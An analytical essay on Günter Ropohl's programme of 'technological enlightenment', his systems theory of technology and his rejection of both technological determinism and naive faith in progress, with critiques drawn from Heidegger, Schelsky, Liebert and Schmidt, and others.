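# Günter Ropohl's "Technologische Aufklärung" and his rejection of technology pessimism

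## What did Ropohl mean by "technological enlightenment"?

By "technological enlightenment" (*technologische Aufklärung*), the German engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl (1939–2017) meant a programme of public understanding. He thought people should learn how technology comes about and how it affects them, well enough to direct it by reason. He believed this was possible because people make technology and should, in principle, be able to master what they make. He thought they often fail to do so largely because they understand it poorly.

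Ropohl began as a production engineer. He studied mechanical engineering and philosophy in Stuttgart and earned his doctorate in engineering in 1970 with a dissertation on flexible manufacturing systems. In 1978 the University of Karlsruhe accepted his habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies German scholars for a professorship. He held a chair of general technology in Frankfurt from 1981 to 2004. His habilitation thesis became his main theoretical work. He published it in 1979 as a "systems theory of technology" and later renamed it so that readers would not associate him with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who used "systems theory" for something quite different. The third edition is *Allgemeine Technologie* (2009).

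*Technologische Aufklärung*, which Suhrkamp published in 1991, collects twelve essays. The first introduces the philosophy of technology, and the second argues that technological enlightenment is unavoidable. The others cover nature, human needs, economic action, work, the metaphor of the machine, culture, schooling, computers and progress. In the table of contents, Ropohl summarised each essay as a chain of keywords, which shows the order of the steps in his argument. He set out much of the reasoning that connects these steps again in *Allgemeine Technologie*, which cites the 1991 book where it uses the term "technological enlightenment".

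### The quarrel he entered

Germans had been arguing about technology since the late 1960s. The debate began with the ecological crisis of exhaust gases, polluted rivers and plastics that do not decay. In 1972 the report *The Limits to Growth* also warned that industry would use up the earth's raw materials. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky had already argued in 1961 that technology follows an inner law and leaves people nothing to decide (the technocracy thesis), while the Critical Theorists of the Frankfurt School, including Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas, blamed the existing relations of power. Ivan Illich recommended that people limit themselves, which Ropohl disparagingly called a bicycle culture.

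Ropohl's account of this quarrel in *Allgemeine Technologie* is distinctive because it treats both the damage and the outcry as signs of a lack of insight into how technology works. Pollution shows that people do not yet control their technical processes. He saw the same lack of insight in forecasts of exhaustion that hardly allow for new kinds of technology, and in the belief that technology is a demon with a will of its own. He thought critics of consumer goods had a point about cars and television but often forgot how far such things had widened people's experience. To describe the situation, he borrowed the American sociologist William Ogburn's concept of cultural lag, in which material culture changes first and ideas and morals trail behind.

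This view is vulnerable because someone who pollutes a river may understand what the waste does and carry on because it is cheaper. Ropohl knew this, and his theory gives economic interests a large place, but the list in his introduction heavily emphasizes ignorance as the common cause.

### What counts as technology

Ropohl meant enlightenment through a science of technology, a science he thought hardly existed yet. German has two words where English usually has one, and Ropohl kept them strictly apart. He used *Technik* for technology itself and *Technologie* for the science of it, following Johann Beckmann, who founded the subject in 1777. The adjective in his title therefore refers to the science.

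Ropohl defined technology as comprising (a) the set of useful, artificial, material objects, (b) the set of human actions and institutions in which such objects come into being, and (c) the set of human actions in which people use them. This wording, from the 2009 edition of *Allgemeine Technologie*, is more precise than that of the first edition. The Association of German Engineers adopted the definition in its guideline on technology assessment, and the Brockhaus encyclopedia also adopted it.

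Cars show why he wanted all three parts. In a dispute with the philosopher Armin Grunwald, Ropohl (2009) pointed out in *Technikverständnis und Gesellschaftsbild* that unsold cars standing in a yard emit nothing. The emissions begin when people buy the cars and drive them. To estimate the total, one multiplies the emissions of a single car by the number of cars and the hours people drive them. The first figure depends on engineers' design decisions, and the other two depend on what millions of drivers do. Anyone who looks only at the unsold car sees a mere potential, and won't understand how it came to have a combustion engine or what that engine does to the air.

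Ropohl's definition of technology is a compromise between two older usages. Many engineers use the word only for machines and apparatus, which makes technology look separate from human beings. Social scientists often follow Max Weber, who counted any skilled procedure as a technique, including prayer and lovemaking. Ropohl also rejected this usage because it covers all human practice. If a government tries to solve a problem with machines by changing the law, a critic may complain that it is fighting technology with more technology. On Ropohl's account, this critic has confused two meanings of the same word.

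Ropohl did not claim to have found the essence of technology, which Martin Heidegger and others had sought. In *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion*, Ropohl (2010) wrote that definitions are neither true nor false, only more or less useful, and that they cannot take the place of theory and evidence. This also applies to his own definition, which includes human action. It lets him say that technology always involves people, but it does not settle how much freedom those people have, so he needed a theory to address that.

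### People and machines as one unit

The theory starts from the sociotechnical system, in which people and technical objects act together as one unit. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term around the end of the 1950s, as Ropohl (1999) recounts in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*. Earlier researchers on industrial work, following Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford, had asked how to fit workers to the machinery. The Tavistock researchers wanted to design the machinery and the social conditions of work together, so that work could be both efficient and humane. Ropohl extended their idea from the factory to technology in general.

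Ropohl defined a system as a set of four sets, S = {A, F, K, P}. A contains the system's attributes and F the functions that connect them, which together describe its behavior as seen from outside. K contains its parts and P the relations among them, which together describe its internal structure. Each part may be a smaller system, and the whole may belong to a larger one. In his view, several general laws follow from this, and the most important for technology is that different structures can produce the same function, which he called equifunctionality.

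In Ropohl's theory, a person, a company or a whole society acts by turning one situation into another according to a goal. He divided action among three subsystems. One carries out the physical work, one handles information, and one sets the goals. Because of equifunctionality, a machine can take over many human functions, and Ropohl exempted only goal-setting. He regarded the transfer of functions to machines as a further case of the division of labour, with the machine taking the place of another worker.

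His example is the pocket calculator. Its owner can find the square root of any number without having learned how, because the device contains somebody else's skill. Ropohl compared this to what sociologists call an institution, a pattern of behaviour that has become independent of the individuals who began it and that shapes those who come later. People who use the calculator also adopt the pattern, much as children adopt the habits of their elders. The chapter on the technisation of society in *Technologische Aufklärung* also discusses these two processes, institutionalisation and socialisation, under those names.

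From this he concluded, in a pun he liked to use, that "every invention is an intervention". A new device makes possible a new pattern of action, so technical change is social change from the start. He also concluded that people who use technical products rely on the abilities of strangers and sometimes submit to goals that those strangers have built in. Ropohl argued that this is the true meaning of "alienation", and that a change of ownership would not remove it, because it comes with the division of work between people and machines. But he thought technological enlightenment can relieve it, and that people who acquire a device should also acquire the understanding that goes with it.

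This promises less than the word "enlightenment" suggests. It is also a little unclear how much understanding would help. Hardly anybody wants to learn the algorithm for square roots before using a calculator, and Ropohl's division of labour would be pointless if they had to. Understanding the goals that somebody has built into a product is more useful, because a user who recognises them can at least object.

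### Why he called it unavoidable

The second chapter of *Technologische Aufklärung* combines these ideas into a diagnosis and a remedy. The summary below puts the argument in logical order and takes some of the connections from Ropohl's later writings.

1. Science, technology and the economy have split into separate sectors. Ropohl found the same split in the philosophy of science and of technology. Engineers, for their part, had modelled their subject on the natural sciences and lost contact with the social ones.
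2. This split goes with a one-sided kind of reason, which he called analytic rationality. It takes a problem apart and deals with each piece by itself. It solves the partial problems and loses sight of the whole.
3. Technisation, the spread of technical objects through work and daily life, has thereby come adrift from purposes that people share. This is the cause of its crisis of legitimacy: many no longer see why they should accept it.
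4. A synthetic rationality must therefore join the separated parts again, in science and also in practice.

In *Allgemeine Technologie*, Ropohl grants that specialisation saves effort and produces a great deal of knowledge. He objects when universities turn this convenient division of labour into a rigid order of subjects, because nobody is then responsible for problems that cross the boundaries. Technology is one such problem. Physics can explain why a motor runs, but not why anyone built it or how it affects a city.

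Ropohl could point out to sceptical colleagues that engineers already practise synthesis on a small scale. Improving a combustion engine requires combining thermodynamics with fuel chemistry, gas flow and crankshaft dynamics, because they all interact in the machine. Mechanical engineering has therefore never been a pure discipline. Ropohl wanted engineers to extend this practice to ecology, economics and politics, and he offered systems theory as the common language. This step is open to doubt, because a vocabulary that covers both engines and parliaments may help people see connections but does not establish which ones are real. Ropohl himself wrote that the separate empirical sciences have to fill in the content.

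The third premise, that technisation has got out of control, is consistent with Ropohl's denial that technology develops by a law of its own. In his theory, people make all technology, but many people and firms act for their own purposes and nobody is responsible for the combined result, which can look like fate to any one of them. He wrote in 1999 that technical change had so far taken place "in a more or less anarchic way", and people can end anarchy by organising themselves.

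Ropohl did not believe in historical destiny, so "unavoidable" makes best sense as a conditional. In *Allgemeine Technologie* he calls technological enlightenment a necessary condition for people to tie technical development to their well-understood needs and the basic values of their society, though they remain free not to try. It is not a sufficient condition, because citizens who understood everything about a technology might still disagree about it or lack the power to change it.

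Ropohl took his definition of technological enlightenment from Habermas, although he found Habermas's general view of technology too sweeping. He defined it as the "translation of technically usable knowledge into the practical consciousness of a social lifeworld", a phrase from a 1968 text. "Practical" is meant in the philosophical sense, concerning how people should act and live together, and the "lifeworld" is the everyday world they share. So it would not be enough for experts to explain to the public how a power station works. People would also have to use that knowledge when considering whether they want one. Ropohl insisted on this elsewhere in the same book, saying that he aimed at "reflexive reason" and not only at the skilful choice of means.

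This also explains why Ropohl ended the chapter's keywords with the phrase "more enlightened continuation of modernity". Many critics of technology held that modern reason itself had caused the damage, and some wanted to go back to nature. Ropohl answered that people had so far used only half of modern reason, the analysis that had given them engines and antibiotics. They still had to add synthesis, but they did not need to give up analysis. In his 1999 essay, he says that thinking in wholes compensates for thinking in parts but does not abolish it.

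### Schools and the two-thirds expert

The eleventh chapter of *Technologische Aufklärung* deals with schools, which become important if ignorance is much of the trouble. Ropohl proposed technological education as a corrective to the humanistic tradition, in which an educated German knew the classics and could leave machines to others. The central theme of this new education was to be material culture, meaning how human needs and human work come together in technology and the economy.

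The usual objection was that physics lessons already covered technology. Ropohl replied that this treated technology as applied natural science, a view that history does not support. Engineers developed control theory for devices such as James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, and biologists adopted the theory only decades later. Learning the physics of the motor also teaches pupils nothing about the people who make and use it.

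Ropohl was just as critical of his own profession. The chapter's keywords include the "esoteric" character of the engineering sciences and a demand that engineers, too, receive a technological education. They also include his best-known label for the person this education should produce, the generalist as a "two-thirds expert". The fraction is presumably figurative, and suggests someone who gives up the last part of specialist depth to follow what several kinds of specialist are doing, but who still knows far more than a dabbler. Ropohl had experience of being a generalist himself. In the preface to his habilitation thesis, he had asked the experts in every field he touched for leniency, and remarked that a specialist knows everything about little while a generalist must accept being reproached for knowing too little about everything.

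The ultimate aim of technological enlightenment was political. Ropohl wanted politicians and citizens to be able to choose what is socially desirable from what is technically feasible. This depends heavily on education, which takes time.

### Did he hide his own premises?

The philosopher Suzana Alpsancar raises a fundamental objection to Ropohl's programme in *Technology assessment as diagnosis of time and theory* (2018), arguing that he derived the idea of technological enlightenment directly from the crises he saw around him. His norms thus rest on a diagnosis of his time, which he never made explicit, according to the German version of the abstract, *Technikfolgenabschätzung als Zeitdiagnose*. Alpsancar uses him as an example to argue that every theory of technology assessment (the systematic study and evaluation of a technology's effects) reflects the period in which it was written and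 that period's values, and that those who want to debate its purpose should make this influence explicit.

The charge of concealment is hard to reconcile with the introduction to *Allgemeine Technologie*. Ropohl spends several pages there on the crises and says that they define the task of the book. He then quotes the philosopher Hans Albert to the effect that decisions underlie all knowledge, and openly states three of his own. He has decided to model technology as a whole. He assumes that people make their technology as they make their history, so that they can in principle plan and control it. And he holds that science does not exist for its own sake and ought to help solve the problems of society.

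Ropohl does not, however, list his diagnosis among the three decisions. He treats all the crises as proof of a lack of understanding, but this is an interpretation that he could have listed as a fourth decision. A Marxist would have blamed the profit motive for the same polluted rivers. Ropohl came close to this reading himself when he called technology, later in the same introduction, on the whole the handmaid of the economy. If that is right, teaching people about technology addresses only part of the problem.

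The introduction also supports Alpsancar's point that the work bears the mark of its period. In the 2009 edition, Ropohl still drew his crises largely from the debates of the 1960s and 1970s, with Schelsky, the limits to growth and Illich in the same places as before, and he wrote in the new preface that he had updated only examples and references. This does not make the programme wrong, but a reader who does not share the alarm that prompted it needs some other reason to accept it. Much then depends on Ropohl's second decision, that people can in principle control what they make, which he states in the introduction but does not yet argue for.

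## Is technology a power that people cannot master?

Ropohl believed that people can control what they make, which set him against some of the best-known twentieth-century writers on technology. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that technological determinism became widespread in the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. Some determinists praised technology for modernising society, while others, with whom Ropohl mostly argued, blamed it for the crisis of culture. Both camps treated technology as the force behind modern life as a whole.

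### The case for powerlessness

Heidegger had the most radical view. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he accepted as correct the definition of technology as a means that people use. But he thought this definition missed what matters and fed a wish to master technology, which grows as technology threatens to slip from human control. He asked what would become of this wish if technology were more than a means. In his view, modern technology is a way in which the world appears to people. They encounter everything, even a river like the Rhine, as raw material or stored power, and they never chose to see it that way. In *The Turning* (1962), he therefore concluded that technology "will never allow itself to be overcome by men". For him, its essence is Being itself, roughly what lets anything appear as meaningful at all, and nobody is master of Being.

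Liebert and Schmidt (2018), in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic*, quote the French sociologist Jacques Ellul as writing in 1990 that the good and bad effects lie in the constitution of all technique, which suggests that nobody can keep the good effects and discard the rest. *Technological Determinism*, a course page of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives a milder reading, in which technology is not necessarily autonomous but is coming to look that way because people have abdicated responsibility for it.

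Ropohl does not answer Ellul by name in *Allgemeine Technologie*, and Ellul does not appear in its name index. Their views may be closer than their reputations suggest. According to Liebert and Schmidt, Ropohl wrote in 1996 that advancing technisation brings growing ambivalences that nobody can eliminate but people can shape.

He quoted three German sociologists. Hans Freyer wrote in 1955 that the new formula was to provide powers and leave their purposes open. Arnold Gehlen wrote in 1957 that science, its technical application and industry had merged into a structure that is itself automated and ethically indifferent. In 1961 Schelsky asked his readers to give up the idea that this process follows a plan they could change or even think over. Schelsky also held that every technical success creates a problem which only more technology can solve. Ropohl explains that in Schelsky's "technocracy"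 even the experts merely carry out what technical perfection requires, so the term does not mean government by experts.

Illich does not quite belong with these writers, because he recommends that people limit themselves, which assumes that they can. Ropohl criticized him on different grounds. He conceded that the point of many innovations is debatable, but he thought that only dreamers could condemn the present level of technology wholesale, since they do not know, or do not want to know, what hardships it has ended. People also tend to forget the needs that technology reliably meets and notice the ones it doesn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to go back to nature, but a weaker one to someone who asks how much technology is enough.

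### Does making imply mastering?

In an interview published in 1976, Heidegger said that technology in its essence is something people cannot master on their own. Ropohl replied in half a sentence of *Allgemeine Technologie* that people should in principle be able to master what they create themselves, though he immediately admitted that they were having considerable trouble doing so.

The inference from making technology to mastering it does not work as it stands. People also make traffic jams and languages, but nobody controls either. Liebert and Schmidt give the technical example of engineers who try to exploit self-organisation, for instance in synthetic or altered organisms that act and replicate on their own. To do this, the engineers have to create unstable states, in which a tiny nudge can have a large effect, so they can never fully control the details. Liebert and Schmidt also think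 that nuclear technology offers no real prospect of being reshaped, because every attempt to ease its problems produces new ones. These examples give Heidegger little support, though, because the difficulty comes from physics and biology.

Ropohl's own theory also counts against a strong reading of his premise, since in it the actions of many firms may combine to produce a result that none of them wanted. Ropohl writes that people can usually explain such a result only afterwards. He must therefore mean something modest by "mastering", closer to correcting a course (feedback control, in his terms) than to setting it in advance.

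The argument from making does establish that if a technology seems to confront people as an alien power, that power must come from other people, from the combined effect of many people's actions, or from nature. In the third chapter of *Technologische Aufklärung*, Ropohl listed Heidegger, together with the philosophers Friedrich Dessauer and Ernst Bloch, under "metaphysical misreadings" of invention. He contrasted these with an explanation in terms of human consciousness. *Allgemeine Technologie* contains such an explanation. In it, an invention comes about when an individual connects knowledge of a technical possibility with an idea of what it could be used for, which requires no source beyond the human mind.

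### Did Heidegger play on words?

In 2010 Ropohl also attacked Heidegger's statement that the essence of technology is nothing technological. He called it nonsense and accused Heidegger of mixing two meanings of "technology" and hiding this for rhetorical effect. He asked whether, by the same reasoning, the essence of philosophy would be nothing philosophical. He labeled Heidegger's view of technology an overpowering fate sent by Being, and counted it among the interpretations too speculative for a critical realist to follow.

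Heidegger has a good defence here. Feenberg explains in *Heidegger and Marcuse* that the sentence deliberately separates two accounts of technology. The instrumental account deals with devices and how they serve human desires. The ontological account, to which "essence" belongs, deals with how a spirit of planning and control structures the whole world people live in. On this reading, Heidegger is no more equivocating than someone who says that the rules of chess are not a chess piece, so Ropohl's joke about philosophy fails.

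But if, as this defence holds, "essence" has nothing to do with devices and their uses, then the claim that people cannot master the essence of technology has no bearing on whether they can clean up a river or ban a chemical. Feenberg, who is sympathetic to Heidegger, criticises him for seeming indifferent to the threat from actual technology, and notes that he neither describes the new era he hopes for nor proposes a way to reach it. Feenberg also doubts Heidegger's history, because ancient mining looked much like modern technology on a smaller scale, and some modern work, for example on the Internet, looks a lot like craft.

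So Ropohl and Heidegger were largely answering different questions, and Ropohl could have simply pointed this out. But Heidegger's question still raises a problem for Ropohl, because a programme for bringing technology under rational control is a rather pure case of the will to mastery that Heidegger described. Ropohl begins to answer this by insisting that reason must examine ends as well as means, but a Heideggerian would ask where those ends come from if technology has already shaped how people see the world.

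### Does technology develop by an inner law?

The sociologists' claims are easier to test. Ropohl splits technological determinism into two theses. The first, genetic determinism, is that technology develops by an inner law, whatever people want. The second, consequential determinism, is that the effects of existing technology on people's lives are unavoidable. One could accept either thesis and reject the other.

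Ropohl saw genetic determinism as resting on the "technological imperative", the idea that whatever can be made will or must be made. He wrote that as a moral rule this would be immorality openly proclaimed. It is also false as a description, because a great many inventions have never been put into practice, and patents far outnumber the innovations that reach the market.

This refutes the crude version of determinism. A more careful determinist could reply that the inner law works by selection, and that most inventions fail because better ones beat them. On that view, we should expect unused patents. To answer this, Ropohl has to show that something other than technical merit determines which inventions succeed, which his economic theory is meant to do.

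He also looked at developments that do seem to force one another along, and distinguished four kinds:

- In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, every improvement in spinning prompted an improvement in weaving, and the other way round, so that the machines would keep pace. But manufacturers could have set up two of the slower machine, or run the faster one part-time. They developed new machines because they wanted the highest return.
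- Early steam engines worked badly because the piston fitted the cylinder imprecisely. This spurred engineers to develop more accurate machine tools.
- One technical system may yield an unwanted by-product, so that people need a second system to use it or get rid of it. Filters and treatment plants added on to protect the environment are the standard example.
- If a city keeps installing traffic lights, it eventually reaches a point at which the lights would block the traffic unless a central system coordinated them.

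Ropohl denies technical compulsion outright only in the first case. In the other three, he admits that technical imperfections exert a certain pressure. He argues that demand is still the driving force, since people want the engine or the lights to work better, and that technology therefore follows no inner law.

That seems right about whether anyone takes the next step, but less convincing about which step they take. Once people want a tighter cylinder, the steam engine largely determines that they need a more precise way to bore it. The demand for coordinated traffic lights arises only in a city that already has cars. Earlier technology thus narrows later choices and creates some of the wants that drive them. In *Críticas recientes al determinismo tecnológico*, Amán Rosales sets Ropohl and other critics against Spengler, Heidegger, Ellul and Schelsky, and concludes that nothing justifies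 a complete determinism but that we should allow for a partial or weakened form. Ropohl's four cases fit this conclusion rather well.

### Do existing machines leave people no choice?

Germans often call the pressure of existing technology a *Sachzwang*, a technical constraint. Ropohl found both parts of the word ambiguous. *Sache* can mean a technical object, but also any state of affairs, including economic ones unrelated to technology. *Zwang*, strictly speaking, is a compulsion that nobody can escape. He tested the supposed constraints against this strict meaning.

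A factory that has already spent money on old machines could replace them at any time if it had the funds, so the restriction is economic. Compatibility is a similar restriction. Europe rejected a single standard for household plugs because adapters are much cheaper than rewiring every building. People can even change a standard with enough effort.

Networks are a harder case, and Ropohl distinguishes two kinds. A telephone is only the end piece of a telephone network, so people who choose to buy one also choose the network, and he does not want to call their dependence on it a constraint. Supply networks for energy and materials are different because households could in principle supply themselves locally, yet most currently have to fit in with the central system. Ropohl accepts that this is a real compulsion for now, but traces it to earlier decisions that people could reverse in the long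 run. He says almost all irreversibility is relative to the effort needed to undo it. He considers even global technisation irreversible only as long as nobody seriously tries to limit and then reduce the world's population, which would be a very large undertaking.

Irreversible by-products remain a hard case. The laws of nature make many processes yield something unwanted along with the product, such as waste or waste heat. When the by-product is irreversible, as with nuclear fission, the people who run the process create a genuine constraint on later generations. Ropohl admits this without qualification. His only consolation is that people can decide to stop using such systems and meet their needs in another way, although those who inherit the waste can no longer make that choice about it.

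The argument works against strict consequential determinism, but that target is a bit too easy. Almost everyone who complains of technical constraints means that escaping them costs too much, not that it is logically impossible. Calling the obstacle economic does not help someone who cannot pay, and the cost itself depends partly on the objects, such as how much copper is in the walls and how many walls contain it. Grunwald (2026), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie*, strikes a better balance. He reports that technology assessment has always rejected technological determinism, and adds that available technology strongly influences people in turn, because they arrange their lives around it and acquire new needs.

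Ropohl used a milder term for this influence, the "dominance of things". He wrote that it extends only as far as people accept it to avoid costs or social penalties, and that nonconformists have always been able to resist it. He suspected that people who dramatise technical constraints measure them against an ideal of unlimited personal autonomy, and blame unfamiliar machines for restrictions found in any society.

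### The hidden rule of producers

If things influence people but have no power of their own, somebody must have given them that influence. Ropohl writes in the 2009 edition that the rule of things is really the hidden rule of those who produce them. This is his most interesting replacement for the inner law.

Private users usually come across a finished product and adopt the goal built into it, rather than starting with a goal and looking for a device that serves it. Ropohl compared such products to social institutions, but one can usually identify who created a product, whereas nobody knows who began most customs. The firms that launched the mobile phone are known, for example, even if, as Ropohl grants, they probably did not foresee how far it would change society.

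Ropohl compared three explanations of why firms produce some things and not others. The first is that research keeps creating new possibilities, which determine what comes onto the market. This does not explain why so many inventions go unused. The second is that new products arise from people's needs. But industry neglects many needs, such as wholesome food, good housing and jobs that do not damage people's health, as well as the basic needs of poor countries. The third explanation, the expected return on capital, accounts for both the unused inventions and the neglected needs, because firms leave an invention or a need alone when they expect no profit from it.

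This is also Ropohl's answer to the determinist who appeals to selection. He treated the push of new technical possibilities and the pull of needs as necessary conditions for an innovation, since a firm needs a possibility to exploit and customers who will buy. The sufficient condition is that a firm expects an adequate profit. To the objection that firms lack the information to maximise profit, he replied that they still choose the most profitable of the options they know, and that if they also have other goals, what matters is which goal carries the most weight. He offered little systematic evidence for this ranking, and his rule fits public projects badly, as he implicitly recognised by saying that the state should step in where the prospect of profit is too weak.

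Ropohl concluded that if technical development has any inner law, it is the law of capital. Even this law holds only as far as people believe that increasing monetary value is the sole source of human progress. He added that the minority in charge of technical development still controls it, but the majority has lost control over that minority's plans and decisions.

Both halves of that last claim are hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. Ropohl himself says that firms aim at profit, that their power over users is a side effect they often neither intend nor see, and that competition can lead to results nobody wanted. A manager who ignored returns would presumably lose out to one who didn't. In that case the minority controls its own products but not their combined result, and "rule" is a strong word for that. This is close to the view of the American political theorist Langdon Winner.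 *Technological Determinism* summarises him as saying that individual developments may be under control while technological change as a whole drifts.

The weaker version does fit Ropohl's 1991 diagnosis that technisation had become independent, which sounds like something Schelsky could have written. But a process can be independent of the public and still depend on people's decisions. The 2009 account suggests how this happens. A small number of producers decide, each for the sake of returns, and everyone else encounters the result only once it is settled. Schelsky described that experience accurately but, in Ropohl's view, drew the wrong conclusion from it. Organisation can change such an arrangement, which would be impossible if technisation followed an inner law.

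### The opposite error

By the time of the 2009 edition, many sociologists had long since turned against determinism, and Ropohl thought they had gone too far. The ninth chapter of *Technologische Aufklärung* had already criticised both technological and sociological determinism and argued that technology and society pervade each other. He later criticised social constructivism, a school that formed in the 1980s around researchers such as Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. They held that social groups negotiate what a technology becomes, and that which version succeeds depends more on interests and power than on technical quality.

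Ropohl illustrated his objections with a case from his own field, machine tools. In the late 1940s engineers had two ways of automating a lathe or a milling machine. They could record a skilled worker's movements on tape and play them back, or they could write the instructions in advance with a computer, which was called numerical control. Industry adopted numerical control, and the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred it because it took power over production away from the workers. Ropohl granted that this may have played a part, but he thought that managers wanted such power chiefly to cut costs. He also pointed out that numerical control could produce the curved surfaces of turbine blades and aircraft parts, which the average skilled worker could not, and that no negotiation could have changed this.

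A constructivist could answer that it mattered who needed curved surfaces, since the recorded method might have been good enough for a workshop that made simpler parts. Ropohl acknowledged that Noble's own account was subtler than what his followers made of it. He also agreed that technical development is a social process, an idea he had put forward himself in 1979, and he included the constructivists' cultural influences in his model as one factor among several. But it annoyed him that they talked of "arenas" and "negotiation" without specifying who negotiates what with whom, and that they left out business, the social force he considered strongest. In 2010 he added that they also had little to say about how people use technology and what follows from it.

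These criticisms do not apply to all self-described constructivists. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* combines the study of particular designs and the disputes over them with a critique of technological civilisation as a whole, which draws on Heidegger and especially the early Frankfurt School. The milder constructivists would probably accept most of Ropohl's model, but the turbine blade remains an objection to the view that everything about a machine is open to negotiation.

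## Why did he also reject uncritical faith in technology?

Ropohl defended technology against people who saw it as fate, but he did not expect it to improve human life by itself. The last chapter of *Technologische Aufklärung* deals with that expectation, the belief in progress. He considered it naive because it treats several hopes as one, and only some of them have come true.

### What has progressed?

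Ropohl begins the chapter by noting that people have become far better at making things than at judging what they ought to make. He then traces the history of the idea of progress and divides its hopes into collective and individual ones. He finds growth in the collective goods of knowledge and ability, material prosperity, and freedom and justice, but disappointment in the individual hopes for morality, sensitivity and happiness.

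The difference probably arises because collective goods can accumulate. One generation leaves its libraries, power stations and constitutions to the next, but everybody has to learn kindness from scratch. Technology sharpens this contrast, because engineers can build a skill such as finding square roots into a device, but nobody has managed to do this with honesty.

Progress in justice is hard to separate from moral progress. A society that abolishes torture has become more just, but many of its members have presumably also changed their minds about how prisoners may be treated, and that would be moral progress. It is also hard to tell whether people are less happy than their ancestors or just less happy than they had hoped to be. Ropohl needs only the second for his argument, since he wants to show that knowledge and wealth can grow without making people happier.

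He concluded that real technical progress requires social progress. This reverses the usual order, in which technology advances first and a better society follows. His sixth chapter, on the future of work, suggests what he meant. Compensation theory holds that when machines take over tasks and some workers lose their jobs, the same development creates enough new jobs elsewhere. Ropohl countered by citing the limits of growth, and discussed new working hours and a right to an income in place of a right to work. Under such arrangements, a machine that replaces workers can give people leisure, where it might otherwise leave them unemployed.

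This is too strong as a strict condition, though. Vaccines have saved lives in societies with very little freedom or justice, and Ropohl himself credited technology with ending great hardships, which it did without the reforms he wanted. More plausibly, the social order affects how much of a technical gain reaches people, and which people it reaches.

### Innovation as an end in itself

Ropohl returned to the subject in *Zukünftige Technologien*, an essay from about 2007. He compared the way his contemporaries talked about innovation to the Roman motto that seafaring is necessary. They argued that firms must keep introducing new products to survive global competition, that successful firms bring growth and jobs and pay for the welfare state, and that innovation therefore serves the common good.

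Ropohl objected that nobody in this chain of reasoning asks whether the new products are any good. Economists leave that question to the market, but buyers can judge a product only after a firm has introduced it, which is too late to have much influence. Market demand also reflects only the needs of people who can pay. He wrote that measuring need by demand would lead to the conclusion that billions of people who cannot afford food do not need it.

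He therefore distrusted the claim "we need this technology". He defined needs as what a person requires to stay alive and to develop, and interests as the aims that people or organisations pursue with whatever power they have. By this definition profit is an interest, because a firm could survive just by covering its costs. This is slightly oversimplified, since such a firm may struggle to raise capital, but the distinction is still useful for asking whose needs a particular innovation meets and whose interests it serves.

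### Help and harm from the same machine

In the introduction to *Allgemeine Technologie*, Ropohl gives several examples of technology helping and harming at once. He mentions industrial pollution, and also that cars and television have opened up new experiences but use up scarce resources and change people's habits in ways that are not always welcome.

Factory work is perhaps the most instructive case. New machines raised productivity and quality and spared workers much physical effort. But assembly lines and partly automated machines often made the psychological and social conditions of work worse, so making work more humane had to become a research programme of its own. Ropohl quotes Marx's remark that it was stupid of the machine-breakers to fight the machinery instead of its capitalist use. He partly agrees, but adds that bad use, capitalist or not, is still a problem of technology, because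 his definition of technology includes the use of machines.

Ropohl thought a good judge of technology would consider both sides. He complained that critics of technology forget the hardships it has ended, but this is truer of some writers than of the public. Kistler compared decades of German opinion polls in *Die Legende von der „Technikfeindlichkeit“*, an essay in the same volume as Ropohl's on innovation, and found that hardly anyone answered consistently against technology. In surveys between 1984 and 2002, most people expected more advantages than disadvantages from technology in medicine, at work and at home. They were much more sceptical of large-scale technologies, and their view of nuclear power never really recovered after Chernobyl. Kistler warns that the percentages depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Still, the public seems to have distinguished between technologies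 much as Ropohl wanted.

### Is the harm built in?

In *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic*, Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Cornelius Schmidt argue that technology is ambivalent in its scientific and technical core, before anybody uses it. They criticize technology assessment for looking for ambivalence mainly among the consequences. They take their concept of ambivalence from the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who used the word for cases in which people achieve what they were striving for and discover that it is not what they wanted, or even that it prevents what they wanted.

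They distinguish several types:

- A technology may have a good effect and a bad one together. The first biofuels were supposed to protect the climate and the environment, but had unwanted consequences of their own.
- It may serve two purposes. A plant that enriches uranium can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs.
- It may do harm through its success. A single car is no problem, but mass motoring brings road deaths, pollution and climate change.
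- Its promoters may promise more than it can deliver, as Liebert and Schmidt suspect of "clean" nuclear fusion.
- The intended effect may itself be questionable, as with new weapons.

Liebert and Schmidt want assessors to look for these ambivalences during research. They say that the line between basic research and technical development is disappearing, and that corrections made after development now have little chance of succeeding.

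Ropohl's account can accommodate much of this. The inflated promises are claims people make about a technology, so they are not part of its technical core. Uranium enrichment and mass motoring fit his point about the unsold cars, that an artefact is only a potential until somebody uses it. Ropohl also had a term for harm that originates in the object. In his 2009 dispute with Grunwald, he called emissions an "inherent" consequence of the car, because they follow from how a combustion engine works, and damage to health a "secondary" one, because it depends on further steps, such as where the fumes go and who breathes them. He considered inherent consequences the hard core of any technology assessment and criticised Grunwald and his colleagues for leaving them out. Nine years before Liebert and Schmidt, he had already asked assessors to examine how the technology itself works.

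He was more hopeful than they are about what to do next. He thought the most promising method was to prevent inherent harm at the source. If engineers developed an emission-free vehicle, nobody would have to study the effects of its emissions. This works for exhaust fumes because people want transport, and a different engine can provide it. It does not work for uranium enrichment, because the power company and the bomb-maker want the same capability. Engineers cannot design an enrichment plant that is useful only to the power company, so governments have to control who runs it and how.

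Self-organising technology is an even harder case for Ropohl. His method assumes that engineers know what their device will do well enough to estimate its inherent effects, but they often lack that knowledge about organisms that replicate and change on their own. He can therefore accept that ambivalence begins in the technical core, but he has to give up some of his confidence in redesign. The remaining options are to regulate how people use the technology or to do without it.

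### Who controls the computer?

In the seventh chapter of *Technologische Aufklärung*, on human and "artificial" intelligence, Ropohl put only "artificial" in quotation marks. He granted that computers achieve things analogous to intelligence, but held that technical information processing has limits. He also distinguished subjective from objective information, presumably meaning the difference between what a person learns from a message and the signals a machine stores.

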